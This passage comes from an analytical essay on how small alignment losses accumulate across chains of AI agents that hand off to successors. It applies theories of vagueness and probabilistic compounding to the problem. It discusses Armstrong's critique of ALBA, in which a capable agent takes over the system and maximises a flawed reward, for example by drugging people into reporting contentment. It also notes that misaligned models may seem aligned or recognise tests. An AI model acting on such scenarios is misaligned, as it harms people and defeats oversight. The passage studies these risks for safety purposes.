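A predicate can also be hard to apply because it combines several qualities. Suppose "aligned" covers honesty and obedience, and a developer can measure both exactly. Honesty is the share of its own mistakes that an agent reports, and obedience is the share of instructions it carries out as given. The table below gives the scores of three agents. The last two columns average each agent's scores, first with equal weights and then with honesty counting three times as much as obedience.

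| Agent | Honesty | Obedience | Equal weights | Honesty counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.9125 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.8750 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.860 | 0.8950 |

B is better than A with equal weights and worse when honesty counts triple. If w is the weight on honesty and 1 − w the weight on obedience, the two agents tie when

0.95w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.85w + 0.95(1 − w),

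which gives w = 0.6. A principal who cares about both qualities but has never thought about their exchange rate has no fact in her head that puts w on one side of 0.6 or the other.

A and B are probably not equally aligned either. If they were, any improvement to A's alignment would make it better aligned than B. But if A's obedience rises from 0.80 to 0.81, most people who couldn't choose between A and B before still can't. Philosophers use this small-improvement argument to show that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. If that is true of A and B, the phrase "barely less aligned", on which premise (2) depends, has no definite meaning for a hand-off from A to B.

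The third agent shows how this can do damage in a chain. Suppose A hands over to B, and a reviewer who weights the two qualities equally records an improvement from 0.875 to 0.900. B then hands over to C, and a second reviewer, who is more worried about dishonesty, counts honesty triple and records an improvement from 0.875 to 0.895. Both reviewers report progress, yet C is less honest and less obedient than A. Vagueness is not the cause, since every score in the table is exact. Using the same weights for both reviews would have prevented the error, as would comparing C directly with A.

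Real assessments are similarly mixed. Claude Opus 5 did better than any earlier Anthropic model on the company's automated behavioural audit, in which software tests a model across many simulated situations. But it invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

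### Armstrong's objection

In the examples so far, "aligned" means the same thing for every agent in a chain, however capable. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, questioned this assumption in a criticism of ALBA, a proposal by Christiano. In ALBA, humans train a weak agent, which becomes a slower but more capable agent when given more time and resources. That agent trains the next weak agent, and the process repeats. The aim is to keep the agents aligned as their capacity grows. Armstrong thought the proposal was good in practice, but he doubted that "aligned" had a meaning separate from capacity.

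His example begins with a reward function r, a rule that scores outcomes. It matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. Each agent in the chain trains the next, and if the humans never look for stranger test cases, the best they can hope for is that the agents' rewards converge on r. Eventually some agent, n, is powerful enough to take over the system, and it does so with the full agreement of the agent before it, because they share the same objective. Agent n then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness, and continues to maximise r.

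For instance, r might count the people who say they are content. This is a reasonable measure while an agent can do little more than give advice, but an agent that could drug the whole population would get a perfect score by doing so.

Armstrong asks when the agents went out of alignment. Depending on the sense of "aligned", it was at agent n, which did the harm, at the first agent, whose reward already had the flaw, or at the human who started the process. The disagreement between these answers is therefore a case of ambiguity. The more serious difficulty is that no agent's goals need to have drifted, since capacity grew while the values stayed the same.

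This complicates the running example, which gives each agent a single misalignment score. If Armstrong is right, the score depends on both the agent's values, v, and its capacity, c, and should be written m(v, c). A developer who checks only that v stays the same across each hand-off finds no loss, even as m(v, c) rises from a harmless level to a catastrophic one. The no-loss premise would still be true, but the developer would be wrong to think that the chain met its condition.

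Christiano agreed in the comments that it was reasonable to question whether his abstractions made sense, and that his approach might well break down there. He still thought "aligned at capacity c" could plausibly mean that an agent has competence c and tries to do what we want on every input, not just everyday ones. If an agent gives its successor an objective that humans can clearly see is against their interests, it has on the face of it failed to try to do what we want. Armstrong's chain would then contain an agent that was not aligned.

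Christiano granted that the disaster could happen in other ways. An agent might not know how to tell its successor to leave humans in meaningful control, or it might generalise in an unintended way. He saw these as problems to take one at a time rather than decisive objections to the concept. He also called "benign" extremely informal, but thought it was likely to be more useful than "aligned at capacity c".

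Armstrong answered that the core problem seemed to be finding out what humans really want in all circumstances, including exotic ones. Christiano did not think that an agent had to solve this first. He wrote that he doesn't know what Armstrong really wants even in mundane circumstances, but that it is easy to describe a state in which he tries his best to help Armstrong get it, even if one of them were an alien. He compared such an agent to a supervised learner, a program trained on examples with correct answers. In his view, that program is basically trying to do what he wants but could fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong said that the possibility of such a failure probably summed up his whole objection.

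Christiano and Armstrong did not settle the matter. Christiano thought that unreliable generalisation was a general problem in machine learning, which could arise even with the correct reward function, and that researchers could treat it separately from ALBA. Armstrong disagreed, and thought ALBA was unnecessarily complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward function. Another commenter pointed out that ALBA aims for each strengthened agent to give better feedback than a human could, which should prepare later agents for less ordinary situations. Armstrong said this was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice.

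Christiano's definition seems to remove the word's vagueness, but only if it holds "on every input". "Doing its best" can mean the same thing for a weak agent and a strong one, as it does for a child and an adult. But an agent that tries to help in every tested situation may not do so in the situations that only a stronger agent could bring about, and those are the ones that matter further along the chain.

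### Replacing the word with a number

An obvious way to make a vague predicate precise is to replace it with a numerical threshold, such as the principal's cut-off of 0.25 in the approval example. Premise (2) is then false at the hand-off from agent 12 to agent 13, where the score crosses the threshold. Moving the threshold only changes the hand-off at which the premise fails.

Defining "aligned" by a precise threshold removes the puzzle, but it makes the premise that a small loss never turns an aligned agent into an unaligned one plainly false. Anyone who wants to argue that small losses never matter has to go back to using "aligned" vaguely.

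A threshold also leaves open whether the score measures what the developer cares about. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. The model scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Anthropic doesn't claim that a model scoring 0.798 on the first task would be importantly different, and presumably it wouldn't be. Anthropic wants to know whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons of known kinds, and it admits that this is difficult to say with full confidence. It therefore treats Opus 5 as having that ability and applies the corresponding protections. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case when the protections are not too burdensome, because it makes the exact boundary matter less.

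A number can also stop being informative. Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 passes the thresholds on all but two, so the tasks no longer show that a model falls short. Anthropic now relies more on its staff's daily experience with the model, which doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers, and on signs that AI has not doubled the pace of the company's progress. "Close to replacing" is also vague, but it better matches what Anthropic wanted to know.

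Other evidence can outweigh test scores even when the scores still separate models. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then asked both to run a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs, and Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts and got stuck checking its own work. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other. These experiments were small, but they contributed to Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 was the less capable model in this field.

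These thresholds all concern capability. A threshold for alignment would probably be harder to trust, because a misaligned model might well have a reason to seem aligned, whereas a model rarely has a reason to seem more capable than it is. Anthropic saw elevated signs that Opus 5 recognised when it was being tested, though fewer than in some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

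### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's overall ratings use graded words. In July it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", a model from earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Someone who read only these two ratings might conclude that the newer model was less aligned.

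The cards don't support that conclusion. Anthropic changed the word earlier, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it rated the risk as "low rather than very low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Assessors' confidence can change without any change in a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model has the best scores of any to date on the behavioural audit and is much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

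The ratings also depend on things other than alignment. The August risk report divides its case into separate claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophic harm. A model could become more aligned and still get a worse rating because it was better at hiding its actions. Some rating changes only correct the text. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary didn't match the body of the document.

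The same word can also hide a real difference. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Opus 4.6 came before Mythos Preview, so "very low" later covered models that Anthropic considered riskier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk "very low" and adds that it is higher than for previous Sonnet models.

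In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to taking comfort from such ratings. Anthropic had described the risk from Opus 4.8 as unchanged from Opus 4.7. He argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the true risk keeps rising while the absence of a disaster makes people think it is falling. The repeated "very low" is compatible with both his view and the opposite one, since a risk could double and still be very low.

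Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, an existing model that it had already rated "very low", and that the alignment properties Opus 5 showed were no more concerning. This argument does not rest on a vague word alone or on a tolerance principle. It is close to the no-loss premise, except that Anthropic could compare only the properties it had observed.

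## Which premise fails, according to the main theories of vagueness

In the running example, the three-line argument leads to a false conclusion, because agent 21 scores 0.42 and is clearly unacceptable. Premise (1) is true by stipulation, so either premise (2) or the reasoning must be at fault. A few philosophers would reject (1) anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unger and Wheeler held that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing at all. On that view no agent was ever acceptable, so it can't help someone decide which agents to approve.

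A theory that rejects premise (2) must also answer the questions Graff (2000) raises in *Shifting Sands* about why we can't say which step fails, even when we know all the relevant measurements, and why the premise attracted us. The main theories answer some of these questions better than others, and they imply different advice for a board deciding whether to approve the next hand-off.

### Epistemicism: a boundary nobody can find

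Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. Williamson, a leading defender of the view, maintains that when someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one, the pile stops being a heap at one particular grain, though nobody can ever find out which. In the running example, on this view, exactly one of the fourteen hand-offs between agent 7 and agent 21 goes from an acceptable agent to an unacceptable one. Premise (2) is false at that hand-off, and ordinary logic needs no revision.

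Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, discusses a simplified version of one argument for this view. Suppose someone tells several cooperative, all-knowing people to say "Yes" if and only if a certain borderline object is a heap. If they all carry out the instruction, they all give the same answer. All-knowing reviewers of a delegation chain would likewise stop at the same agent, which suggests that there is a line for them to find. Dorr replies that for a borderline object, it may be indeterminate whether a given answer carries out the instruction, in which case we have no reason to expect all-knowing people to react alike.

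To explain why we can't find the line, Williamson compares it to the number of people in a crowded stadium. A spectator who guesses 20,000 and happens to be right doesn't know that there are 20,000 people, because he would have made the same guess if there had been 20,001. Knowledge of this inexact kind requires a margin for error. For agents, the principle is easy to confuse with tolerance:

- **Tolerance:** if agent n is acceptable, then agent n+1 is acceptable.
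- **Margin for error:** if someone *knows* that agent n is acceptable, then agent n+1 is acceptable.

Suppose the hidden boundary is at 0.25, so that agent 12, at 0.24, is the last acceptable agent. Tolerance fails at the hand-off to agent 13. The margin-for-error principle still holds there, because nobody knows that agent 12 is acceptable. A reviewer who approves agent 12 is right, but she would probably have approved agent 13 as well and been wrong. The principle is more plausible than tolerance because it requires only that knowledge not depend on this sort of luck.

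According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Williamson holds that margin-for-error principles, unlike tolerance principles, generate no paradox. The reason is that the principle's conclusion is weaker than its premise. If a developer knows that agent 7 is acceptable, it follows that agent 8 is acceptable, but not that she *knows* it is. She needs that knowledge to apply the principle again, and she can get it only by examining agent 8. In the running example she can't, because agent 8 is a borderline case.

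The paradox returns if people who know something always know that they know it, which philosophers call the KK principle. The developer then knows that she knows agent 7 is acceptable. If she also knows the margin-for-error principle, she can deduce, and so know, that agent 8 is acceptable. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that she knows agent 21 is acceptable. Williamson therefore rejects KK. *Williamson on vagueness, the margin of error principle, and the KK principle* (2023) raises difficulties for his approach, and rejecting KK has an odd consequence. Each hand-off removes one layer of knowledge, so nine layers of "she knows that she knows" about agent 0 would give her knowledge that agent 8 is acceptable. Since nobody can know that, nobody has nine layers even about an agent with a perfect score.

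Dorr identifies another difficulty. The stadium could easily have held one more person, but if a score of 0.24 counts as acceptable, it could not have failed to count as acceptable unless the word "acceptable" had a different meaning. To repair this, Williamson looks at the judgement instead. People might easily have used "acceptable" slightly more strictly, and a reviewer who said "0.24 is acceptable" would then have said something false. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles still don't cover cases of inexact knowledge in which the quantity in question stays the same in all the situations close to the actual one.

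The main objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems to fix the boundary at one exact place. No developer or philosopher has ever chosen 0.25 over 0.26. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. He says that if speakers are equally reluctant to call someone thin and to call him not thin, then "thin" is false of him by default. Dorr wonders whether some cases are too evenly balanced for such a default to settle, such as a mountain's name that fits two candidates equally well.

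If epistemicism is true, a board that approves only agents it knows to be acceptable will refuse some acceptable ones. With the boundary at 0.25, it would approve agents 0 to 7 and refuse agents 8 to 12, which are also acceptable. It can't avoid these refusals by reasoning from one agent to the next, because knowing that one agent is acceptable doesn't guarantee knowing that the next one is.

### Supervaluationism: some link fails, but no particular one

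Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. In Kit Fine's 1975 theory, our use of a vague word leaves its meaning incomplete, and we could complete it in many ways, each with an exact cut-off. A sentence is true if it is true on every permissible completion, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose the cut-off for "acceptable" could fall at any of the fourteen hand-offs between agent 7 and agent 21. Agent 7 is acceptable on all fourteen sharpenings, agent 12 on nine and agent 21 on none. "If agent 12 is acceptable, so is agent 13" is true on thirteen sharpenings and false on one, so it is neither true nor false. But premise (2) covers all the hand-offs, and every sharpening puts the cut-off at one of them, so the premise is false on every sharpening and therefore false.

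It follows that some hand-off turns an acceptable agent into an unacceptable one, though this isn't true of any particular hand-off. Similarly, if a company has promised to hire one of fourteen applicants but hasn't yet chosen, it will hire one of them, though it isn't yet settled that it will hire any particular one.

Critics find this hard to accept as an account of truth, because we normally expect a true claim that something exists to have a true instance. Fine's theory also counts "agent 12 is either acceptable or not acceptable" as true, although neither half is true. Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, accepts these oddities because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

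Graff objects that the theory doesn't explain why premise (2) seemed true. Fine suggested that the failing step appears arbitrary, like the straw that breaks the camel's back. Graff replies that arbitrariness doesn't usually mislead us. If someone keeps tugging your ear, you will eventually get angry, and although it is fairly arbitrary which tug does it, nobody concludes that one more tug can never make the difference.

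The running example places the edges of the borderline region at exactly 0.15 and 0.40, but "clearly acceptable" seems to be as vague as "acceptable". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A supervaluationist who can't say exactly which sharpenings are permissible faces the original puzzle again, this time about "clearly acceptable".

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, recommends that we generally reason from a premise only if it is true on every sharpening. Premise (2) fails this test. The no-loss premise, that a successor at least as aligned as an acceptable agent is also acceptable, passes because an equal or better score can't put the successor on the wrong side of the cut-off, wherever the cut-off falls.

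Keefe also allows people to stipulate that a borderline case counts, which narrows the permissible sharpenings for the purpose at hand. Suppose a board stipulates that agent 10 is acceptable. Agents 8 and 9 score better, so they become acceptable too. But agent 11 remains borderline, since the cut-off could still fall right after agent 10. The board can therefore approve one agent this way without being permitted to approve the next.

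### Degree theories: the shortfalls add up

Counting sharpenings gives each agent a fraction, such as 9/14 for agent 12. Degree theorists use numbers like these to explain why each step seems harmless. Dorothy Edgington calls hers verities, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth. A clearly true sentence has verity 1, a clearly false one has verity 0, and the verities of compound sentences behave like probabilities.

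If the verity of "agent n is acceptable" falls in equal steps from 1 at agent 7 to 0 at agent 21, each of the fourteen hand-offs lowers it by 1/14, or about 0.07. The conditional "if agent 12 is acceptable, so is agent 13" rules out the combination in which agent 12 is acceptable and agent 13 isn't. That combination has verity 9/14 − 8/14 = 1/14, so the conditional has verity 13/14. Every conditional in the borderline region has this verity, and the seven before that region have verity 1. Considered separately, then, each conditional is either clearly true or almost clearly true.

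Edgington's rule concerns the shortfall of a sentence, which is 1 minus its verity. In a valid argument, the shortfall of the conclusion C is at most the sum of the shortfalls of the premises P₁ to Pₖ:

1 − v(C) ≤ (1 − v(P₁)) + (1 − v(P₂)) + … + (1 − v(Pₖ)).

Ernest Adams had proved the corresponding rule for probabilities. In the running example it gives these results:

| Conclusion | Sum of the premises' shortfalls | Lowest verity the rule allows | Actual verity |
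|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 is acceptable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 8 is acceptable | 1/14 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Agent 10 is acceptable | 3/14 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Agent 14 is acceptable | 7/14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 21 is acceptable | 14/14 | 0 | 0 |

The rule allows a conclusion to exceed this minimum, but here none does. Making each loss smaller doesn't help either. With a loss of 0.01 per hand-off, the chain takes 26 hand-offs to go from its last clearly acceptable agent to its first clearly unacceptable one. Each conditional then has a shortfall of only 1/26, but the shortfalls still add up to 1.

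Many other degree theorists calculate the degree of a compound sentence directly from the degrees of its parts, for instance by giving "A and B" the lower of the two. Agent 14 is worse than agent 13, so the sentence "agent 14 is acceptable and agent 13 is unacceptable" is absurd. Yet its two parts have degrees 7/14 and 6/14, so this rule gives the whole sentence 6/14, whereas Edgington gives it 0.

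Degree theorists also disagree about validity. Some say that in a valid argument the conclusion is never less true than the least true premise. Keefe shows that modus ponens is then invalid. If A has degree 0.5 and B has degree 0.2, a common definition gives "if A then B" degree 0.7, so the conclusion, B, is less true than either premise. Others require only that wholly true premises lead to a wholly true conclusion. This keeps modus ponens valid but gives no guidance when a premise is slightly less than wholly true. Edgington says that such definitions leave us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness", and her rule is meant to avoid this.

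Keefe's main objection concerns the three-line version of the argument, which uses a single general premise. On Edgington's theory premise (2) has verity 0, so near-truth can't explain why it seems true. Edgington treats the long series of conditionals as basic and derives the general premise from it. Keefe finds this an unlikely account of what people believe. People think that one hundredth of an inch is too little to make someone stop being tall, and this supports the general claim directly, without anyone surveying the conditionals one at a time. A theorist could instead give a general claim the degree of truth of its least true instance, which would make premise (2) nearly true. But then two premises, one wholly true and the other nearly so, would lead directly to a clear falsehood.

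A board could use Edgington's rule by keeping a running total. If it requires a verity of at least 0.9, it can approve agent 8 based on agent 7, but not agent 9, whose verity is about 0.86. The board cannot measure verities, however, and the equal steps in this example are an assumption. The rule still shows that the board must become less confident in its approvals as the chain gets longer, unless someone obtains new evidence.

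### Contextualism: the boundary moves away

Contextualists think that the standards for a vague word change as people use it. In Hans Kamp's 1981 version, anyone who judges agent 12 acceptable adds that judgment to the context in which she judges agent 13. The two agents are so similar that agent 13 must count as acceptable in that context. Each instance of premise (2) is therefore true. Kamp holds that the general premise is still false because adding it to the context makes the context incoherent. This requires an unusual rule for "every", since a general claim is normally true if all its instances are.

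Graff, who later published under the name Fara, reaches a similar result with ordinary logic. In her view a boundary always exists, but it "can never be where we are looking". If two things are similar and we are comparing them, a vague word must apply to both or neither. While the reviewer compares agents 12 and 13, the boundary cannot fall between them, but it may lie between agents 16 and 17. When the reviewer compares that pair, the boundary moves somewhere else.

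Graff explains the movement by people's interests. "Tall" means roughly "having significantly more height than is typical", and what counts as significant depends on what someone wants. A person making coffee doesn't replace a few spilled grains, because the trouble of measuring them would outweigh any benefit, so the two amounts are the same for present purposes. But if he is trying to tip a finely balanced scale with coffee grounds, one grain could matter, and nobody would be tempted to deny it.

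This may be the best explanation of why reviewing a chain one neighbour at a time feels safe. If "acceptable" works like "tall", the board is right each time it judges that an agent and its predecessor deserve the same verdict, and examining the pair more closely would reveal no mistake. But the standard changes between comparisons, and no single standard makes all the judgements true, so together they don't show that agent 21 is acceptable.

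Suppose, however, that the board considers all 21 comparisons together. Then there could be no boundary, although agent 0 is clearly acceptable and agent 21 clearly isn't. Graff considers this a serious worry about her theory. She replies that the pairs can't all be the same for present purposes at once. Ignoring every difference would defeat the purpose of using the word, so at least one difference has to count, and the boundary goes where drawing it causes the least trouble.

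Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both Graff's view and contextualism. One of his arguments uses a sentence like "If agent 7 is acceptable, then agent 8 is too, and if agent 8 is, then agent 9 is". The word "acceptable" appears only once, so it should have a single meaning throughout, as "now" does in "Jack is tired now and Jill is too". The standard therefore seems unable to change, yet the sentence is as tempting as the original argument. Diana Raffman, a contextualist, replies that the standard for "big" changes in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", even though the word isn't repeated.

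In a story of Graff's, an art collector keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and someone gives her a canvas that shades gradually from red to orange. If she cuts it in two without thinking, she can hang the halves and truthfully say that each room has the right colour. If she studies the canvas for the exact place to cut, she never finds it, because the colours on either side always look too similar. A review board will probably also find it easier to draw a line before it compares two neighbouring agents.

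The board should also ask whose interests set the standard. Graff calls this a delicate question and mostly leaves it aside, but it matters a great deal for a delegation chain. A reviewer in a hurry has more to lose by examining small differences, so more of them will be insignificant to her, but they may still be significant to the original principal.

Raffman later held instead that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even when the context is fixed. A speaker who runs down a series of ages could stop applying "old" to ballerinas at 33 or at 32, and neither choice would be a mistake. Premise (2) is false whichever stopping place she uses. If someone asks the board why a loss of 0.02 matters now when it didn't last time, the board can answer that it had to stop somewhere and that this was a permissible place, though an earlier or later one might have been too.

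### Strict-tolerant logic: steps that cannot be chained

Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij accept every small step but reject chaining the steps together. Their strict-tolerant logic has two standards for applying a vague word. Suppose there is an exact cut-off at 0.25, and two agents are similar if their scores differ by at most 0.02. An agent is strictly acceptable if it and every agent similar to it are on the good side of the cut-off. It is tolerantly acceptable if at least one of these agents is.

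Agents 0 to 11 are then strictly acceptable. Agents 12 and 13 are only tolerantly acceptable, and agent 14 is not acceptable by either standard. (The borderline region is narrower here than in the running example, to keep the numbers simple.) An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true.

A single small step is always valid in this sense. If agent n is strictly acceptable, its successor is on the good side of the cut-off and is therefore at least tolerantly acceptable. So the strict acceptability of agent 11 supports the conclusion that agent 12 is acceptable, and even that agent 13 is. It doesn't support the same conclusion about agent 14, because that would require starting again from agent 13, which isn't strictly acceptable. Premise (2) is likewise tolerantly but not strictly true, so people are right to find it appealing,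 but it can't serve as a premise.

The drawback of this logic is that a valid argument from A to B and another from B to C no longer guarantee a valid argument from A to C. Ordinary reasoning depends heavily on that guarantee. Mathematicians, for example, prove a lemma and then build on it without going back to the axioms. Defenders of the logic can reply that exact words have no borderline cases, so the two standards coincide and the guarantee still holds in mathematics. But most reasoning outside mathematics uses at least some vague words, and people would need to know when they could safely build on an earlier conclusion.

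For a board, the difference is between approving an agent on direct evidence and approving it because it is similar to another agent. The board may approve agent 8 because it is barely worse than agent 7, which the board has tested thoroughly against the principal's wishes. When it considers agent 9, it shouldn't treat the approval of agent 8 as another thorough test. A register that lists agents 7 and 8 only as "approved" doesn't record the basis for each approval.

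### Where the theories agree

The five theories give different verdicts on agent 8, the first borderline agent. An epistemicist can say that agent 8 is acceptable although nobody can know this, while a supervaluationist says that the claim that it is acceptable is neither true nor false. Edgington gives the claim a verity of 0.93. For Graff, agent 8 is acceptable while the board is comparing it with agent 7. In strict-tolerant logic, the board may infer that agent 8 is acceptable but may not use that conclusion as a premise for another.

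The main theories of vagueness agree about agent 21. Each either rejects premise (2) or rules out using it repeatedly, so under all of them a developer cannot infer from small losses alone that the end of a long chain is acceptable. A developer can therefore reject the three-line argument without deciding which theory is correct.

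## How small losses add up, and when they do not

A faulty argument can have a true conclusion, so a developer who rejects the three-line argument still doesn't know whether her own chain is safe. To find out, she needs to know how far the chain moves. If m(n) is the misalignment score of agent n and Lₖ is the loss at hand-off k, then

m(n) = m(0) + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ.

An agent's margin is the distance between its current state and the nearest state that is not clearly acceptable. In the running example, the first agent's margin is 0.15. How long the margin lasts depends on both the size and the pattern of the losses.

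### Steady, growing and shrinking losses

The table compares six patterns. The last two columns give the hand-offs at which the score first passes 0.15 and 0.40, the edges of the borderline region.

| Loss at each hand-off | Score after n hand-offs | Passes 0.15 | Passes 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 every time | 0.02n | 8 | 21 |
| 2% of the remaining alignment | 1 − 0.98ⁿ | 9 | 26 |
| 10% of the present misalignment, starting from 0.02 | 0.02 × 1.1ⁿ | 22 | 32 |
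| 0.02/n | 0.02 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 1,015 | about 272 million |
| 0.02/n² | 0.02 × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | never | never |
| 0.10, then half as much each time | 0.20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) | 3 | never |

If every hand-off loses the same amount ε, then n hand-offs lose nε. If each hand-off instead preserves 98% of the remaining alignment, then 0.98ⁿ of the original alignment remains after n hand-offs. The chain can then run slightly longer before too much alignment is lost, because each hand-off removes 2% of a smaller amount.

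Multiplication is more dangerous when the misalignment itself grows by a constant factor. Suppose the first agent has a misalignment score of 0.02 and each successor is 10% more misaligned than its predecessor. This could happen if a less aligned agent is also worse at aligning the next one, as with Gandhi and his pills. The first hand-off adds only 0.002 to the misalignment, a tenth of the loss in the running example. But the chain stays clearly acceptable for only 21 hand-offs, and after 32 it is clearly unacceptable. A developer who measured the first loss and assumed that later losses would be the same would expect the chain to stay clearly acceptable for 65.

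Losses can shrink at every hand-off and still add up to too much, though they seem much safer when they shrink as in the earlier example, where each was half the one before. Suppose developers keep improving their methods, so that the nth hand-off loses only 0.02/n. The second then loses 0.01 and the hundredth loses 0.0002, yet the score still passes 0.15 at hand-off 1,015.

If hand-off n loses 0.02/n, each doubling of the chain adds at least 0.01 to the total loss. Hand-offs 3 and 4 each lose at least a quarter of 0.02, so together they lose at least 0.01. The four hand-offs from 5 to 8 each lose at least an eighth of 0.02, so together they also lose at least 0.01. The same holds for hand-offs 9 to 16, and so on. The sum therefore diverges, meaning that it eventually exceeds any number. If hand-off n instead loses 0.02/n², the sum converges, and the total stays below 0.033 however long the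 chain becomes.

A developer shouldn't put too much weight on whether the total loss converges, since real chains are finite. Losses of 0.02/n at the nth hand-off diverge, but they would take about 272 million hand-offs to produce a clearly unacceptable agent, which is more than 500 years at one hand-off a minute. Losses that start at 0.10 and halve each time converge to a total of 0.20, but the chain leaves the clearly acceptable region at its third hand-off.

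### Losses that cancel

An agent can be more or less cautious than the principal wants. Losses in opposite directions like these might partly cancel, but a score that measures only distance from the principal's wishes doesn't show their direction.

Suppose that each hand-off shifts the agents' caution by 0.02, and that a shift towards timid is as likely as one towards bold. Averaged over many chains, the agents stay exactly as cautious as the principal would like. Any single chain still wanders, and its typical distance from the target after n hand-offs is 0.02√n. It takes 64 hand-offs on average to pass 0.15 and 441 to pass 0.40, which are the squares of the 8 and 21 hand-offs needed in the running example. Cancelling therefore slows the drift a great deal, but a random walk of this kind still passes any fixed limit eventually, with probability 1.

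A slight bias makes the chain drift faster. If the agents become bolder by an average of 0.002 per hand-off, on top of the random movement of 0.02, the bias contributes as much drift as the randomness after 100 hand-offs and more after that. Agents trained from the same model by the same method would probably often err in the same direction, so a developer who expects errors to cancel needs evidence that they are unrelated.

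### A small chance of a serious loss

If hand-offs are like the smoker's cigarettes, most do no harm, but each has an independent chance p of producing a seriously misaligned successor. The chance that at least one of n hand-offs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1%, this is about 9.5% for 100 hand-offs and 63% for 1,000. No agent in such a chain is slightly worse than the one before it, so a developer who looked for gradual decline would find none.

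The formula also applies to trees of subagents, where the overall risk can be much higher than the risk along any single path. If an assistant divides a job among ten subagents, and each subagent divides its part among ten more, down to a third level, every path from top to bottom has three hand-offs and a 0.3% chance of failure. But the whole tree has 1,110 hand-offs, and the chance that at least one fails is about 67%. How much that matters depends on whether one bad subagent can spoil the whole job.

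Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the same formula to the steps of an AI agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. They treat this only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and because the steps are not independent. They cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. They also report that edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap, since they make both the first failure and later ones more likely. These results concern steps within a run, but if hand-offs behave similarly, a chain that has gone slightly wrong is more likely to go wrong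 again.

If each of n hand-offs has a chance p of failing, and the failures may not be independent, the chance of at least one failure is between p and np. The upper limit comes from adding the separate chances, much as Edgington adds shortfalls. For 100 hand-offs at 0.1% each, the range is 0.1% to 10%. The lower figure applies if the hand-offs all fail together or not at all, for instance because every agent is a copy with the same hidden flaw.

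The risk might also fall as the chain goes on. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, proves when a falling risk leaves some chance of never losing the goal, for agents whose actions can put their goal permanently out of reach, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs. Let πₜ be the chance that this happens at step t, given that it has not happened earlier. The chance of never losing the goal is the product of the factors (1 − πₜ). That product is above zero only if the πₜ have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. If πₜ is 1/(t + 1)², for example, half of all runs never lose the goal. If it is 1/(t + 1), only 1% of runs get through 99 steps without losing the goal, and the chance of never losing it is zero. The theorem doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each πₜ is already conditional on no earlier loss.

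### Perfectly rational agents keep their goals

The patterns above are assumptions about what hand-offs do. Deriving the losses from a description of the agents would be better, and two papers attempt this for agents that can rewrite themselves.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Steve Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will want to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. At every step in the paper's model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the policy, or complete rule for acting, that it will follow next. Choosing the next policy is like handing off to a successor. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and a perfectly rational agent makes the choices with the highest expected total.

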